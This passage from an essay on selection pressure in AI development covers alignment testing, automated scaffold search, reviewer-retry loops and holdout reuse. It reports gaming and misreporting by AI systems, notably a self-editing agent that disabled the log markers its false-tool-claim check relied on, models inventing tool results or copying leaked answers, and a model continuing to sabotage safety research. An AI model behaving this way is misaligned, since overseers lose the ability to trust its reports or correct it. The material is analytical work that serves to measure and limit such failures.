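Without training on the test, these odds are 9 × 0.95/0.20, or about 43 to 1. If training on the test cuts the catch rate to 20%, the ratio 0.95/0.20 becomes 0.95/0.80, a fall from 4.75 to 1.19. But that training might also make unsound models rarer. If it lowers their share from 10% to below 2.7%, the final odds are better than 43 to 1, because the better starting odds more than offset the weaker test.

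Whether training could do this depends on what the test measures. Training a model to say that it is honest would probably teach it only to say so. Training it on many varied situations where honesty has disadvantages might make it more honest, but it would also make the test less informative, so the developer would need another test to find out whether the training had worked.

Redrawing costs more when fewer models pass. In the worked example, 87.5% of models pass, so redrawing takes 1.14 attempts on average. If only one model in ten passed, the developer would need ten runs on average, which few companies could afford for their largest models. Testing early checkpoints would be cheaper, since a developer can abandon a bad run before paying for the rest. It might also work better, if models early in training are less able to recognise a test and adjust their answers.

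### An evolutionary model of repeated testing

The calculations so far involve only one release. In practice, developers build new models with the methods and data of earlier ones that did well. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, models this as evolution. Each simulated model is a collection of "beliefs", each with a true value to the world and an alignment signal, which is how good the belief looks on a test. A belief is called deceptive, whether or not there is any intent to deceive, if its value is negative and its signal is positive.

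In each generation, the program scores each model by the average signal of the beliefs that the test questions involve. It then fills the next generation with copies, choosing each model to copy with probability proportional to e^(βF), where F is the model's score. A higher β makes selection stricter.

If value and signal follow bell curves with correlation ρ, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

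1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π),

which is 25% when the test is unrelated to value, about 10% at a correlation of 0.8, and zero for a perfect test. Selection with a test unrelated to value raised the share from 25% to about 35%, averaged over 50 runs.

In this version, stricter selection had little effect on the final share of deceptive beliefs, which stayed between 19% and 21%. It mostly made the population settle sooner. Developers may therefore be wrong to assume that a mild preference for good test scores is harmless, since over enough generations it may have much the same result as a strong one.

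Another version draws beliefs from three clusters: benign, neutral and deceptive. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs at the start, deceptive beliefs made up about 32% at the end. The two figures measure slightly different things. Some beliefs from the neutral cluster also have a negative value and a positive signal, so the true starting share was above 10%.

Later versions of the simulation swap beliefs at random (mutation) and change the tests over time. Eicher finds that deception fell significantly, without a loss of alignment score, only when evaluators improved, tests adapted and models mutated. The simulation contains no language models, and its results depend on how Eicher distributed the beliefs, so the percentages aren't forecasts. It mainly shows that repeated testing can spread a flaw that raises test scores, even when each test is better than chance.

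### What system cards say about the choice

Companies publish safety results in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. In its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported increases in some misaligned behaviours, including overly independent action when the model operated a computer. It said that none "rose to levels that affected our deployment assessment". That statement describes a threshold that a model must meet, like the pass mark in the worked example, but doesn't show whether alignment results influenced which checkpoint reached the assessment.

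Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview gives an alignment result for an earlier checkpoint as well as the final model. According to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, a forum summary, the test placed the model partway through an attempt to compromise safety research, and Mythos Preview was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue. Anthropic decided against a general release, but attributed the decision to the model's large increase in capabilities.

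More capable models may also do better on alignment tests because they are better at working out what the tester wants. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares Mythos to the cleverest candidate ever to take imperial China's civil service exam. In his comparison, the candidate would probably write record-scoring essays on Confucian ethics whatever he believed. If that's right, a test's catch rate can fall without anyone training against it, because developers keep choosing the more capable checkpoint. In the worked example, a fall from 80% to 60% would nearly double the share of passing models that are unsound.

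## Searching over agent scaffolds

A scaffold is ordinary code, so a program can change one piece of it and leave the rest alone, which is hard to do with a checkpoint. In the contract assistant, the scaffold might give the model a tool for looking up statutes, store notes on earlier contracts with the same supplier, and make the model quote each clause before assessing it. It might also rerun the job if the first report is empty, or have the model check its conclusions before anyone sees them. A team can vary all of these to create many scaffolds for one model, then keep the one that scores best.

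Recent papers often call the scaffold a *harness*. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) writes the search as

max over H of J(M, H),

where M is the model, which stays fixed, H is the harness, and J is the average score over a set of tasks.

Searching over code offers more ways to change a system's behaviour than searching over prompt wording. A prompt can ask a model to check its work, but the model may not do it. A few lines of code can run the check every time, discard an answer that fails and start again. *Meta-Harness* (2026), in which a coding agent rewrites harnesses, notes that small changes to memory or retrieval can affect behaviour many steps later. The scaffold also often records what the system did. If the approval metric relies on that record, a code change can alter the evidence as well as the behaviour.

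### How a program designs agents

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, built one of the first programs to search over whole scaffolds written as code. A "meta agent" running on GPT-4 writes the scaffolds, and the cheaper GPT-3.5 does the tasks inside them. The search works as follows:

1. Start an archive with several hand-designed scaffolds, such as one in which copies of the model debate each other.
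2. Show the meta agent the archive and ask for an interesting new design. It describes the idea and then writes the code.
3. Have it review the design twice, for novelty and for mistakes.
4. Run the new scaffold on validation questions. If the code crashes, let the meta agent repair it, up to five times.
5. Add the scaffold to the archive with its score, and return to step 2.

The search runs for 25 or 30 rounds. The meta agent sees the whole archive and decides what to build on, so the search has no rule for choosing parents. Low-scoring designs stay in the archive. Selection pressure comes from the scores listed beside the designs, the instruction to maximize those scores, and the researchers' choice of the best scaffolds at the end.

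| Test | Best hand-designed scaffold | Prompt search (OPRO) | Scaffold search | Scaffold search from an empty archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| Mixed subjects | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| Science | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 | 32.7 |

Each search cost about $300. The gains in reading and mathematics are large, while those in the other two rows are within the margins of error. In mathematics, the search did better without the hand-designed examples. Hu and colleagues suggest that starting without them encouraged more varied designs.

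A search on ARC, a set of visual puzzles, cost about $500. The best scaffold it found solved 13.7% of the test questions, compared with 8.0% for the best hand-designed one. The discovered scaffold itself selects among candidate programs. It writes five, drops any that fail every example, and collects comments on the rest from simulated experts. It then revises them and passes the top three to a final decision step.

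The printed code for this scaffold also contains what looks like a mistake. To avoid repetition, it splits all the comments into single words and keeps one copy of each. This loses their order, so the step labelled "structured feedback" gives the model a jumble of words. Hu and colleagues argue that code makes searched designs easier to inspect, and a reader can find this flaw in the code. But the score did not reveal it, and the search kept it along with whatever made the scaffold work.

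### An agent that edits its own code

In that system, the meta agent never changes. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the agent that solves coding tasks also rewrites its own scaffold, while its weights stay frozen. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change helps. The Darwin version tests changes instead of requiring a proof.

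1. Start the archive with one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files.
2. Choose parents from the archive at random, favouring those that score well and have few working offspring.
3. Give a separate model the log of a task the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software engineer.
4. Have the parent make that change to its own code, producing a new agent.
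5. Test the new agent on 10 tasks, and on 50 more if it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, the best agents then get another 140.
6. Keep every agent that runs and can still edit code, however low its score.

In step 2, an agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + c),

where s is its score and c is the number of its working offspring. An agent that scores 50% and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5. With four offspring, the weight falls to 0.1. An agent that scores 20% and has no offspring gets 0.05, so it still has some chance. The eventual winner on SWE-bench descended from two agents that had scored worse than their parents.

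Over 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14% to 38%. Zhang and colleagues also ran reduced versions of the search:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
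| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

As with GEPA's prompts, always revising the current best did worse than keeping a wider range of parents. But the comparison is somewhat uneven, because the full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the versions in the last two rows cost about $10,000 each.

The winner's Polyglot score was also lower on the full benchmark, at 30.7%, than on the 50 tasks used in the search. The starting agent scored about the same on both, so the smaller set wasn't simply easier. The search probably favoured agents that were lucky on those 50 tasks or especially suited to them.

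Later systems mostly change the method for choosing what to try next. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the productivity of an agent's whole family line. *HarnessFlow* (2026) chooses parents by a tree search of the kind used in game-playing programs. *Meta-Harness* has no rule for choosing parents and lets its coding agent read any earlier harness. The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't edit its own archive or its rule for choosing parents, but *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes newer systems that can edit the procedure that modifies them.

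### A perfect score from a broken check

Zhang and colleagues also used their search to fix a fault in the model. With a very long context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reported results from tools it hadn't run. In one case, it wrote that six software tests had passed.

To detect this, the researchers had the scaffold put special markers in its log whenever a tool ran. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent earned up to one point for avoiding such imitations. Once it had none, it could earn up to one more point for using tools. The researchers averaged this score over three SWE-bench tasks and ran the search for 150 rounds.

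One variant reached the maximum score of 2.0 after two edits. It had stopped writing the markers that the check relied on, although its instructions said not to change them, so the model could go on making false claims without being detected. Another variant scored 1.67 with the check still working. It kept better records of tool use, and its lineage had tried several remedies, including deleting false claims from the output. A team that selected the highest-scoring variant would have chosen the one that disabled the check.

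Nothing in the score indicated a problem. Zhang and colleagues don't describe in detail how they noticed it, but the archive stores every code change, and they traced the perfect score to one edit.

The agent may not have intended to cheat. The edit replaced the markers with a tidier log format, which a programmer might do for ordinary reasons, and the agent couldn't see the code that did the checking. The score would have been the same whether or not the edit was deliberate. Zhang and colleagues report that variants gamed the score more often when the agent could see the checking code, which suggests that informed revision makes the problem worse, but they give no figures. The log edit is also only one case from a search scored on three tasks, so it doesn't tell us how often such things happen.

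The case illustrates how searching over code differs from searching over prompts. A prompt can encourage a model to make fewer false claims, or less obvious ones, but it can't switch off the logging. This search could switch it off because the log that the check relied on was part of the code the search could edit.

### Whether the gains carry over

A scaffold that works only with one model on one benchmark isn't worth much. Zhang and colleagues tested their winners with other models and on the benchmark that the search hadn't used:

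| Scaffold developed on | Tested on | Starting agent | Selected agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| | Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

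The SWE-bench scaffold carried over well to other models, probably because better tools for viewing and editing files help almost any model. The Polyglot scaffold raised the score by 16.5 points with the model it was developed on, but by just over one point with either of the other two. Zhang and colleagues present both results as evidence that the improvements generalize, but the Polyglot results seem too weak to support that.

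The 2024 results are similarly mixed. Scaffolds that Hu and colleagues developed on mathematics scored 69.5% on another mathematics benchmark, against 43.6% for hand-designed ones. They also helped with reading comprehension, but on science questions the best of them scored 29.9%, slightly below the best hand-designed scaffold. On ARC, the scaffold that came first with GPT-3.5 scored 5.0% with Claude Haiku, below a hand-designed scaffold's 6.3%. The one that came third with GPT-3.5 was the best with all three other models. Hu and colleagues think GPT-3.5 is poor at judging its own answers and needs elaborate feedback, while stronger models do better with simpler feedback and more rounds of revision.

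Papers from 2026 report further gains and similar cautions. *HARBOR* (2026) reports that *Meta-Harness* gained 7.7 points on LawBench, a set of legal tasks, while using a quarter as much context. *SoL-Pi* (2026) kept its final test tasks separate from the search and calls its evidence of generalization preliminary. It also cites a study that found limited gains on held-out tasks and warned that overlap between search and test tasks can exaggerate gains. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) fixes the task and the testing procedure so that researchers can compare search methods fairly.

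Gains may also fade as models improve. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that newer models can do well on current coding benchmarks with simpler scaffolds, though they expect tools, external memory and parallel attempts to remain useful for harder tasks.

### Safety before and after the search

None of these scores measures whether the selected scaffold is safer than the one it replaced. Hu and colleagues ran all generated code in isolated containers and inspected it by hand. Zhang and colleagues used sandboxes and time limits, and report no evidence of harmful behaviour in the agents they produced. These precautions are sensible, but neither paper ran the same safety tests on the starting scaffold and the selected one. The closest either comes is the experiment on false tool claims, which scored one safety-related behaviour throughout the search, but the top score in that experiment was false.

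Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next. They suggest including safety in the search's scoring criteria, and cite AgentBreeder, a 2025 system by Rosser and Foerster, in support.

Retries can increase risk even though they look harmless. Suppose that in 0.1% of attempts, the contract assistant emails a confidential draft to the supplier. A scaffold that makes five attempts at each contract raises the risk to about 0.5% per contract, even if it rejects the attempts that went wrong. The winning SWE-bench scaffold restores the original files before it tries again. This works well for software, but a reset can't recall an email that has already been sent.

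### Retrying until a reviewer approves

Many scaffolds have one model write an answer and another review it, repeating until the reviewer approves. One of the hand-designed scaffolds in the 2024 archive did this for up to five rounds, stopping early if a critic marked the answer as definitely correct. The Darwin Gödel Machine added a similar process by itself, in which it made multiple attempts and a second model picked the best.

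Suppose the contract team adds a reviewer model to its scaffold. As in the earlier example of approve-or-reject marks, 30% of drafts are good, and the reviewer wrongly passes 20% of bad drafts and fails 10% of good ones. Each attempt is a fresh draft, and if none passes, the scaffold sends the last one.

| Attempts allowed | Reports the reviewer model approves | Reports that are good |
|---|---|---|
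| 1 | 41% | 30% |
| 3 | 79% | 53% |
| 5 | 93% | 62% |
| 10 | 99% | 66% |

The loop more than doubles the share of good reports, so it is worth having. But with enough attempts, approval approaches 100% however poor the reviewer is, so a high approval rate is no longer good evidence of quality. If the team chooses among scaffolds by this rate, it will favour whichever one retries the most.

Most such loops also pass the reviewer's objections back to the writer, which can help or hurt. Suppose the scaffold continues until the reviewer approves, so every final report is approved with or without feedback. If each draft written after a rejection has a 40% chance of fixing the problem, a 10% chance of getting past the reviewer through better wording alone, and otherwise fails again, 74% of reports end up good. If the 40% and 10% are swapped, only 39% end up good, compared with 66% from fresh drafts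 with no feedback.

Wahi ran loops of this kind on proposed prompt revisions, with a limit of three attempts. He deliberately kept the model that drafted the revisions in the same conversation between attempts, so that it saw all the objections to its earlier drafts. He points out that this also allows a loop to converge on satisfying the grader instead of doing the task. If training has disposed the model to please whoever is judging, it can use the objections to work out what this grader wants.

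Two cases collected by Dharna and colleagues show how a reviewer can fail. In ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles, one model wrote the puzzles and another labelled the skills they required. The first model began adding comments that said simple puzzles required advanced skills, and the second copied these claims into its labels. The developers fixed this by showing the second model only the code. In Rainbow Teaming, an evolutionary search looked for prompts that would make a model respond unsafely, and a classifier scored the responses. The search found prompts that led the classifier to mark safe responses as unsafe, and these prompts filled the archive. A judge that compared responses was more robust than one that scored each response separately.

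A mechanical check is harder to get past with persuasive text, but it can miss cases. The winning SWE-bench scaffold retries when a proposed fix is empty or changes only test files, and it recognizes many test files by a path that begins with "tests/". This works for Django and Sphinx, which supplied the first 60 tasks in the search. In a project that keeps its tests in subfolders, a fix that changed only those tests could pass the check.

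If a scaffold has a retry loop, selection happens once when the team picks the scaffold and again every time it runs. Picking one of 16 scaffolds has the same 2.77-nat limit as picking one of 16 prompts, but the loop has no such overall limit because it selects again on every contract. If it keeps drawing fresh drafts until the reviewer passes one, and 41% of drafts pass, it can move each report by up to 0.89 nats, or about 890 nats over 1,000 contracts.

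The choice of scaffold then depends heavily on who judges the candidates. If the team scores each scaffold by how often its own reviewer model approves reports, the winner may simply have the most lenient reviewer, since the reviewer's instructions are part of the code being selected. Having the legal department rate the final reports avoids this, but it favours reviewer models whose judgments match the lawyers' preferences. If the lawyers like firm conclusions, the winning scaffold may well be one whose reviewer sends back any report that mentions uncertainty. The reviewer will keep doing this on every new contract, with no lawyer involved.

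## Measuring and limiting the pressure

A team that wants to know how much selection went into its product has to keep a record while it is choosing.

### What a selection log shows

A selection log lists every candidate the team tried, every metric it looked at and every round of choosing. It also says what each candidate was a revision of, how many cases it ran on, and why the team kept or dropped it. Suppose the contract assistant's documentation says only that reviewers approve 75% of its reports. The log might add the following:

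| Log entry | What the team can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The team tried 16 prompts on 25 reports each, and they averaged 60% | If all 16 were equally good, luck alone would put the best at about 77% |
| Eight prompts let reports call a clause unclear and averaged 55%, while the other eight averaged 65% | The reviewers seem to mark down admitted uncertainty |
| The team also counted missed clauses, and the winner came eleventh | The two metrics disagree, and the team went with approval |

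The comparison between the two groups of eight prompts draws on 200 reports per group, nearly all from prompts the team discarded. It therefore gives stronger evidence about the reviewers' tastes than 25 reports can give about the winner.

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) published a log of this kind in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. They used GEPA to revise the two prompts of an agent that searches a collection of documents and writes reports with citations. A report scored zero if its answer was wrong, and otherwise scored up to 1 for the quality of its citations.

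| Candidate | Revised from | Validation score | Words in both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | — | 0.672 | 1,069 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.725 | 1,754 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.795 | 2,535 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.867 | 3,068 |
| 4 (winner) | 2 | 0.874 | 3,611 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.805 | 4,039 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.840 | 4,336 |

Candidate 4 beat candidate 3 by 0.007 on 24 validation tasks. In a later test, the difference between the old and new prompts varied from task to task with a standard deviation of about 0.32, so an average over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065. The 0.007 lead was therefore almost no reason to prefer candidate 4, which was 543 words longer. The researchers also measured how much of each prompt consisted of training questions copied out with their answers, which rose from zero at the start to nearly half in the winning prompt.

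### Evidence the search hasn't touched

A fresh holdout gives an unbiased estimate of a candidate's approval rate if the team chooses the candidate before seeing any holdout results. With n independent test cases, the chance that the measured rate is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n). If the team tests k candidates, all fixed before it sees any holdout results, the chance that at least one measured rate is off by more than ε is at most k times that bound.

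This breaks down when the results influence what the team tries next. Suppose someone has to guess 1,000 yes-or-no answers and knows nothing about them. They submit 100 lists of coin flips, reverse every list that scores below 50%, and combine all 100 by majority vote. The combined list will score about 60% on those 1,000 questions, but the same method cannot predict the answers to new ones. Picking the highest-scoring list instead would give about 54%.

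How quickly a holdout becomes unreliable depends on how much information the team gets from it. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out that if all the answers so far fit into b bits, they can lead to at most 2^b different next steps, and a large enough holdout can give accurate results for all of them. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) uses a similar argument for coding agents whose state changes only when the test accepts an update.

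By this reasoning, the contract team would need the following numbers of reports to be 95% sure that every approval rate it measured was within 10 points of the truth:

| How the team uses the holdout | Reports needed |
|---|---|
| Tests one prompt, once | 185 |
| Tests 16 prompts, all written in advance | 324 |
| Tests one prompt in each of ten rounds, learning only pass or fail | 531 |
| Tests one prompt in each of ten rounds, learning the exact approval rate | about 3,900 |

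These numbers are enough even in the worst case, so a team that isn't trying to exploit its holdout could probably manage with fewer.

### Two rules for reusing a holdout

The reusable holdout that Dwork and colleagues designed puts a program between the team and the test data. The team develops a candidate on training data and submits it, and the program compares its training score with its holdout score. If the two are close, the program reports only that they agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the holdout score with random noise added. (The paper's introduction says the training score here, which seems to be a slip, since the team already has that.)

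The number of questions the program can answer grows exponentially with the number of holdout cases, n, as long as the number of overfitted candidates grows no faster than n². Overfitted candidates use up the holdout because each one reveals a noisy reading of it, as *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) propose a rule for competition leaderboards that keeps entrants from learning from small fluctuations in their scores. The leaderboard updates an entrant's score only when a submission beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and it rounds the new score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a margin of 5 points and a previous best of 70%, the leaderboard still shows 70% if the next submission gets 73%, but shows 75% if it gets 76%.

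With k submissions and n test cases, the error in the displayed best score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). On a leaderboard that shows every score, the error can grow with √k. But when only the best score is displayed, entrants get no separate estimate for submissions that fall short, and small real improvements go unreported.

The Ladder also assumes that each entrant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data needed for the Ladder's guarantee is proportional to the number of accounts. A company that tests 27 private variants is in much the same position as an entrant with 27 accounts.

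Reusing evaluation data often does less harm than the worst case allows. Blum and Hardt tried the Ladder on submissions from a real competition and got almost the original ranking, but little overfitting had occurred in that competition. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites studies in which gains on old benchmarks largely carried over to new tests. It suggests that real improvements tend to have short descriptions. To test this, one agent searches using the validation data and passes its findings to a second agent in a short prompt. The second agent has no access to the validation data, so gains that depend on quirks of that data should disappear.

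Prompt search may or may not overfit the validation data. In *The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026), every prompt recipe got a perfect score on both validation and holdout data when the task was easy. In a stress test with nonsense labels, the recipes that reused more validation examples did better on validation and worse on the holdout. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) reports that language models searching for better programs fitted those programs to the benchmark without being prompted to cheat.

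### New test items and new evaluators

Because new test cases correct for luck but not for the judge's own mistakes, Wahi separates independent inputs from independent evaluators. For the contract team, a retest can reveal different things depending on what has changed:

| | Old contracts | New contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Same reviewers | Inconsistent marking | Lucky scores and memorized cases |
| Different evaluator | The reviewers' blind spots | Both luck and blind spots |

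The second evaluator has to make different mistakes from the first. Another panel from the same legal department would probably like firm conclusions just as much. The company could instead take old contracts that later led to disputes and check whether reports on them flag the clauses responsible. That would also help it judge whether deleting a suspicious line from the prompt made the reports better or only less popular.

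Tuning the judge is also a search, and it also needs a holdout. Wahi's field report describes a code-quality judge that he tuned until it matched the reference ratings exactly on 80% of 15 codebases. The same prompt matched on only 52% of the full set of 54. Four rounds of changes to the scoring instructions had not improved agreement. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement from 43% to 52%.

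### Separate topics and repeated searches

Lumer and colleagues designed their test to find out how much of a prompt's improvement survives on unfamiliar material. They divided the tasks by source article, so that no topic appeared in more than one set. The search used 24 training tasks and 24 validation tasks, and the final test had 500 tasks on 254 topics. They ran the whole search three times with different random seeds:

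| Search | Gain on validation | Gain on the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 |

The improvement was real each time, but a team that ran only the first search and reported its validation result would have claimed about 2.6 times the true gain.

The answers copied into the winning prompt could hardly have raised its validation score, because they came from training questions and the validation set shared no topics with those. Lumer and colleagues also tested the winner on the 24 training questions. It gained only 0.090, and its answers were correct no more often than those of the original prompt. With 24 questions, the size of that gain is very uncertain, though the lack of any improvement in correctness is informative.

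They attribute the gap to the winner's curse, which roughly accounts for its size. With a standard error of 0.065, the highest-scoring of six equally good revisions would score about 0.08 too high on average, and the observed gap averaged about 0.11.

The 500 tasks were new, but the judges came from the same company as the agent and the model that rewrote its prompts. As a check, Claude Opus 4.8 also scored 12 of the test tasks. The gain was 0.129 by Claude's scores and 0.069 by the original judges', which is reassuring but rests on very few tasks.

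### Private tests chosen at random

When an outsider evaluates a developer's models, the developer can train for the kinds of task on the test even if no questions leak. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, a paper for NeurIPS 2026) suggests that the evaluator publish its scoring rule but wait until the developer has settled on a model before drawing the task at random from a private collection.

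The developer's best strategy is then to do well on every task it thinks the collection might contain, in proportion to how likely the task is to be there. That can include tasks the evaluator never thought of, if the developer overestimates the evaluator. The contract company could similarly check each month's candidates for one randomly chosen fault, such as misquoted clauses or missed deadlines, without telling the prompt writers which one.

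A score from a single task is very noisy. Using k tasks divides the variance by about k, but every task the evaluator reveals helps the developer work out what the collection contains. If there are N possible tasks and the evaluator has revealed m, Truong and colleagues show that the developer's model falls short of the best one for society by at most

4B × m/(m + N),

where B is the largest difference between two models' scores on any one task. The shortfall can never exceed B in any case, so this guarantee becomes empty once m reaches a third of N. With 400 possible tasks and ten revealed per round, that happens in the 14th round.

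As a remedy, Truong and colleagues propose that the evaluator keep finding and filling gaps in its collection of tasks, using incident reports and audits. In simulations based on a public benchmark, the shortfall kept growing without these corrections but peaked and then declined with them. No real developers took part, and the result depends on what developers believe about the test. Truong and colleagues also acknowledge that adding tasks is slow (HELM, a well-known benchmark collection, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years) and that private tests are harder for the public to audit.

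### Selecting less strongly

A team can also reduce the pressure itself, most simply by comparing fewer candidates. Another way is *quantilization*, which means ranking the candidates by score and picking one at random from the top fraction q. The chosen candidate is then at most 1/q times as likely to have any given trait as one picked at random from all the candidates.

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization for AI agents whose goals leave out some of what their operators care about. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from MIRI, the research institute where she worked, gives the example of an agent whose task is to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

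If the contract team picks at random from the top 4 of its 16 prompts, no trait can become more than four times as common, the same limit as when it picks the best of four. The table compares the true quality of what each method selects in three of the earlier examples. In one, the score is quality plus an unrelated error of equal variance. The other two use Wahi's five-output system, where proxy A overrates rare outputs and proxy B overrates the most common one.

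| Method | Limit on any trait | Unrelated error | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 1× | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Best of 4 | 4× | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Random pick from the top 4 of 16 | 4× | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Best of 16 | 16× | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

When the metric's errors are harmless noise, quantilizing gives up about a third of the improvement. Under proxy A, it does better than best-of-n with any number of candidates, because the overrated outputs are too rare to fill the top four places. It doesn't help under proxy B, because half of the outputs already have the flaw. It also can't undo the influence of prompt writers who know what the reviewers like.

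Stopping early saves money, but the stopping rule has to be based on the right measure. Under proxy A, a team that waited for the score to level off would stop far too late. Using a separate measure of quality avoids this, but the team has to do more testing and misses any gains that later rounds would have brought. If the separate measure is noisy, the team may also stop at a false peak.

Withholding information from the model that rewrites the prompt can also worsen results. When Lumer and colleagues gave that model one total score instead of comments on each part of the reward, the average result on new topics went from a gain of 0.075 to a loss of 0.021, though they ran only two searches of each kind.

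### The safeguards in PROCTOR

Wahi's response to the failures in his field report was a system called PROCTOR, in which no component can both propose a change and apply it. It divides the work among four roles, all played by language models:

- The Critic reads failed training cases and diagnoses the cause, but may not write prompt text.
- The Optimizer drafts a revision from the diagnosis, but can't test or apply it.
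- The Teacher grades the draft against written criteria, but can't change it.
- The Orchestrator runs the tests, applies approved revisions and keeps the records. It is the only one with tools.

Before the Teacher sees a draft, the Orchestrator runs mechanical checks and rejects any draft that adds more than one example, makes more than two edits (or five, if the Critic has called for a restructuring), tells the agent to read files or run commands, or breaks the output format. The Teacher can't overrule a rejection. If a draft passes both the checks and the Teacher's review, the Orchestrator applies it, reruns the training cases and restores the old prompt if the pass rate has dropped.

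The system also sets aside a holdout at the start and never changes it. The other three roles see none of its cases, and the Orchestrator reads only the overall pass rate. Wahi also plants *canary* cases, whose official answers are so wrong that no agent could reach them honestly. If an agent passes one, the system starts an audit for leaked answers. Wahi got the idea from the faulty test case that had exposed agents copying from old result files.

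On the largest set of test cases, one search raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 holdout cases. Wahi says this is the only result for which he would defend a claim that the improvement generalizes. But 10.5 points is only two cases out of 19, and rerunning an unchanged test can move the result by one case. His other holdouts had four to eight cases, and he skips the holdout when there are fewer than 20 cases in total.

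He acknowledges other weaknesses. The Teacher, which approved the six harmful revisions, is a language model judging text written to persuade it. The mechanical checks catch only what their author anticipated, so a draft could get past them by using unlisted words to instruct the agent to open files. The shared instructions allow four edits and three examples per round, but the checks reject more than two edits or one example, so the Optimizer can follow its instructions and still fail. Three of the eleven failure types have no mechanical remedy, including one in which a judge failed an agent for flagging an illegal three-year term instead of a stray semicolon.

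The compliance agent's preamble, which is full of terms the judge rewards, would probably pass every mechanical check. It is a single edit, mentions no tools and leaves the format intact. It would also raise the holdout pass rate, because the same judge scores those cases, so only the Teacher might flag it.

### Why edit limits don't limit behaviour

A limit of two edits per round restricts changes to a prompt's text, but not to its effects. Adding "State a firm conclusion on every clause" is one short edit, yet it changes every report. By contrast, about 1,700 words of copied questions and answers in the research agent's prompts had no measurable benefit.

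One edit can also replace a large block of text, as Wahi's framework paper notes. Ten rounds of two edits each can rewrite most of a short prompt without breaking the rule. Edit limits still make revisions easier to review and slow the copying of test cases into the prompt. But a team that wants to limit changes in behaviour has to measure those changes, for example by running the old and new prompts on the same contracts and comparing how often the reports express uncertainty, how long they are and which clauses they flag.

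### When a safeguard becomes part of the score

Using almost any of these safeguards to accept or reject candidates selects for candidates that pass it, whether or not they have the quality it was meant to check. If a useless revision has a 5% chance of passing a holdout test by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten such revisions will pass.

The objection is correct, but the problem weakens some safeguards far more than others. Reviewers who explain their rejections and allow another try, like PROCTOR's Teacher, are the most affected, because each explanation helps the writer produce something more persuasive. A holdout that reports exact scores in every round is the next most affected. One that reports only pass or fail stays useful much longer, as the earlier figures for the contract team show.

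Canary cases work well for catching an exploit when candidates haven't been selected for avoiding them. Suppose 5 of 100 candidates copy leaked answers, but one of the five skips any answer that looks absurd. A canary with an absurd leaked answer exposes the other four. The fifth still has the highest score, so the team keeps it.

Mechanical checks stay reliable when they test exactly what the team needs. A report that passes a format check is in the right format, however many drafts were tried before it. A search for forbidden phrases is weaker, because a draft can express the same meaning in other words.

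The objection doesn't apply to safeguards that reject nothing. Removing old answer files from the agent's workspace takes away the benefit of looking for them, much as context swapping takes away the benefit of sacrificing the present round. A selection log is also safe as long as nobody chooses candidates based on their logs.

A final holdout avoids the objection only if the team accepts the result. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) warns that a holdout becomes part of the search once a team consults it repeatedly and revises its method in response. If the contract team's chosen prompt does badly on the final test, the team can reject that prompt but needs new contracts to test the next one.
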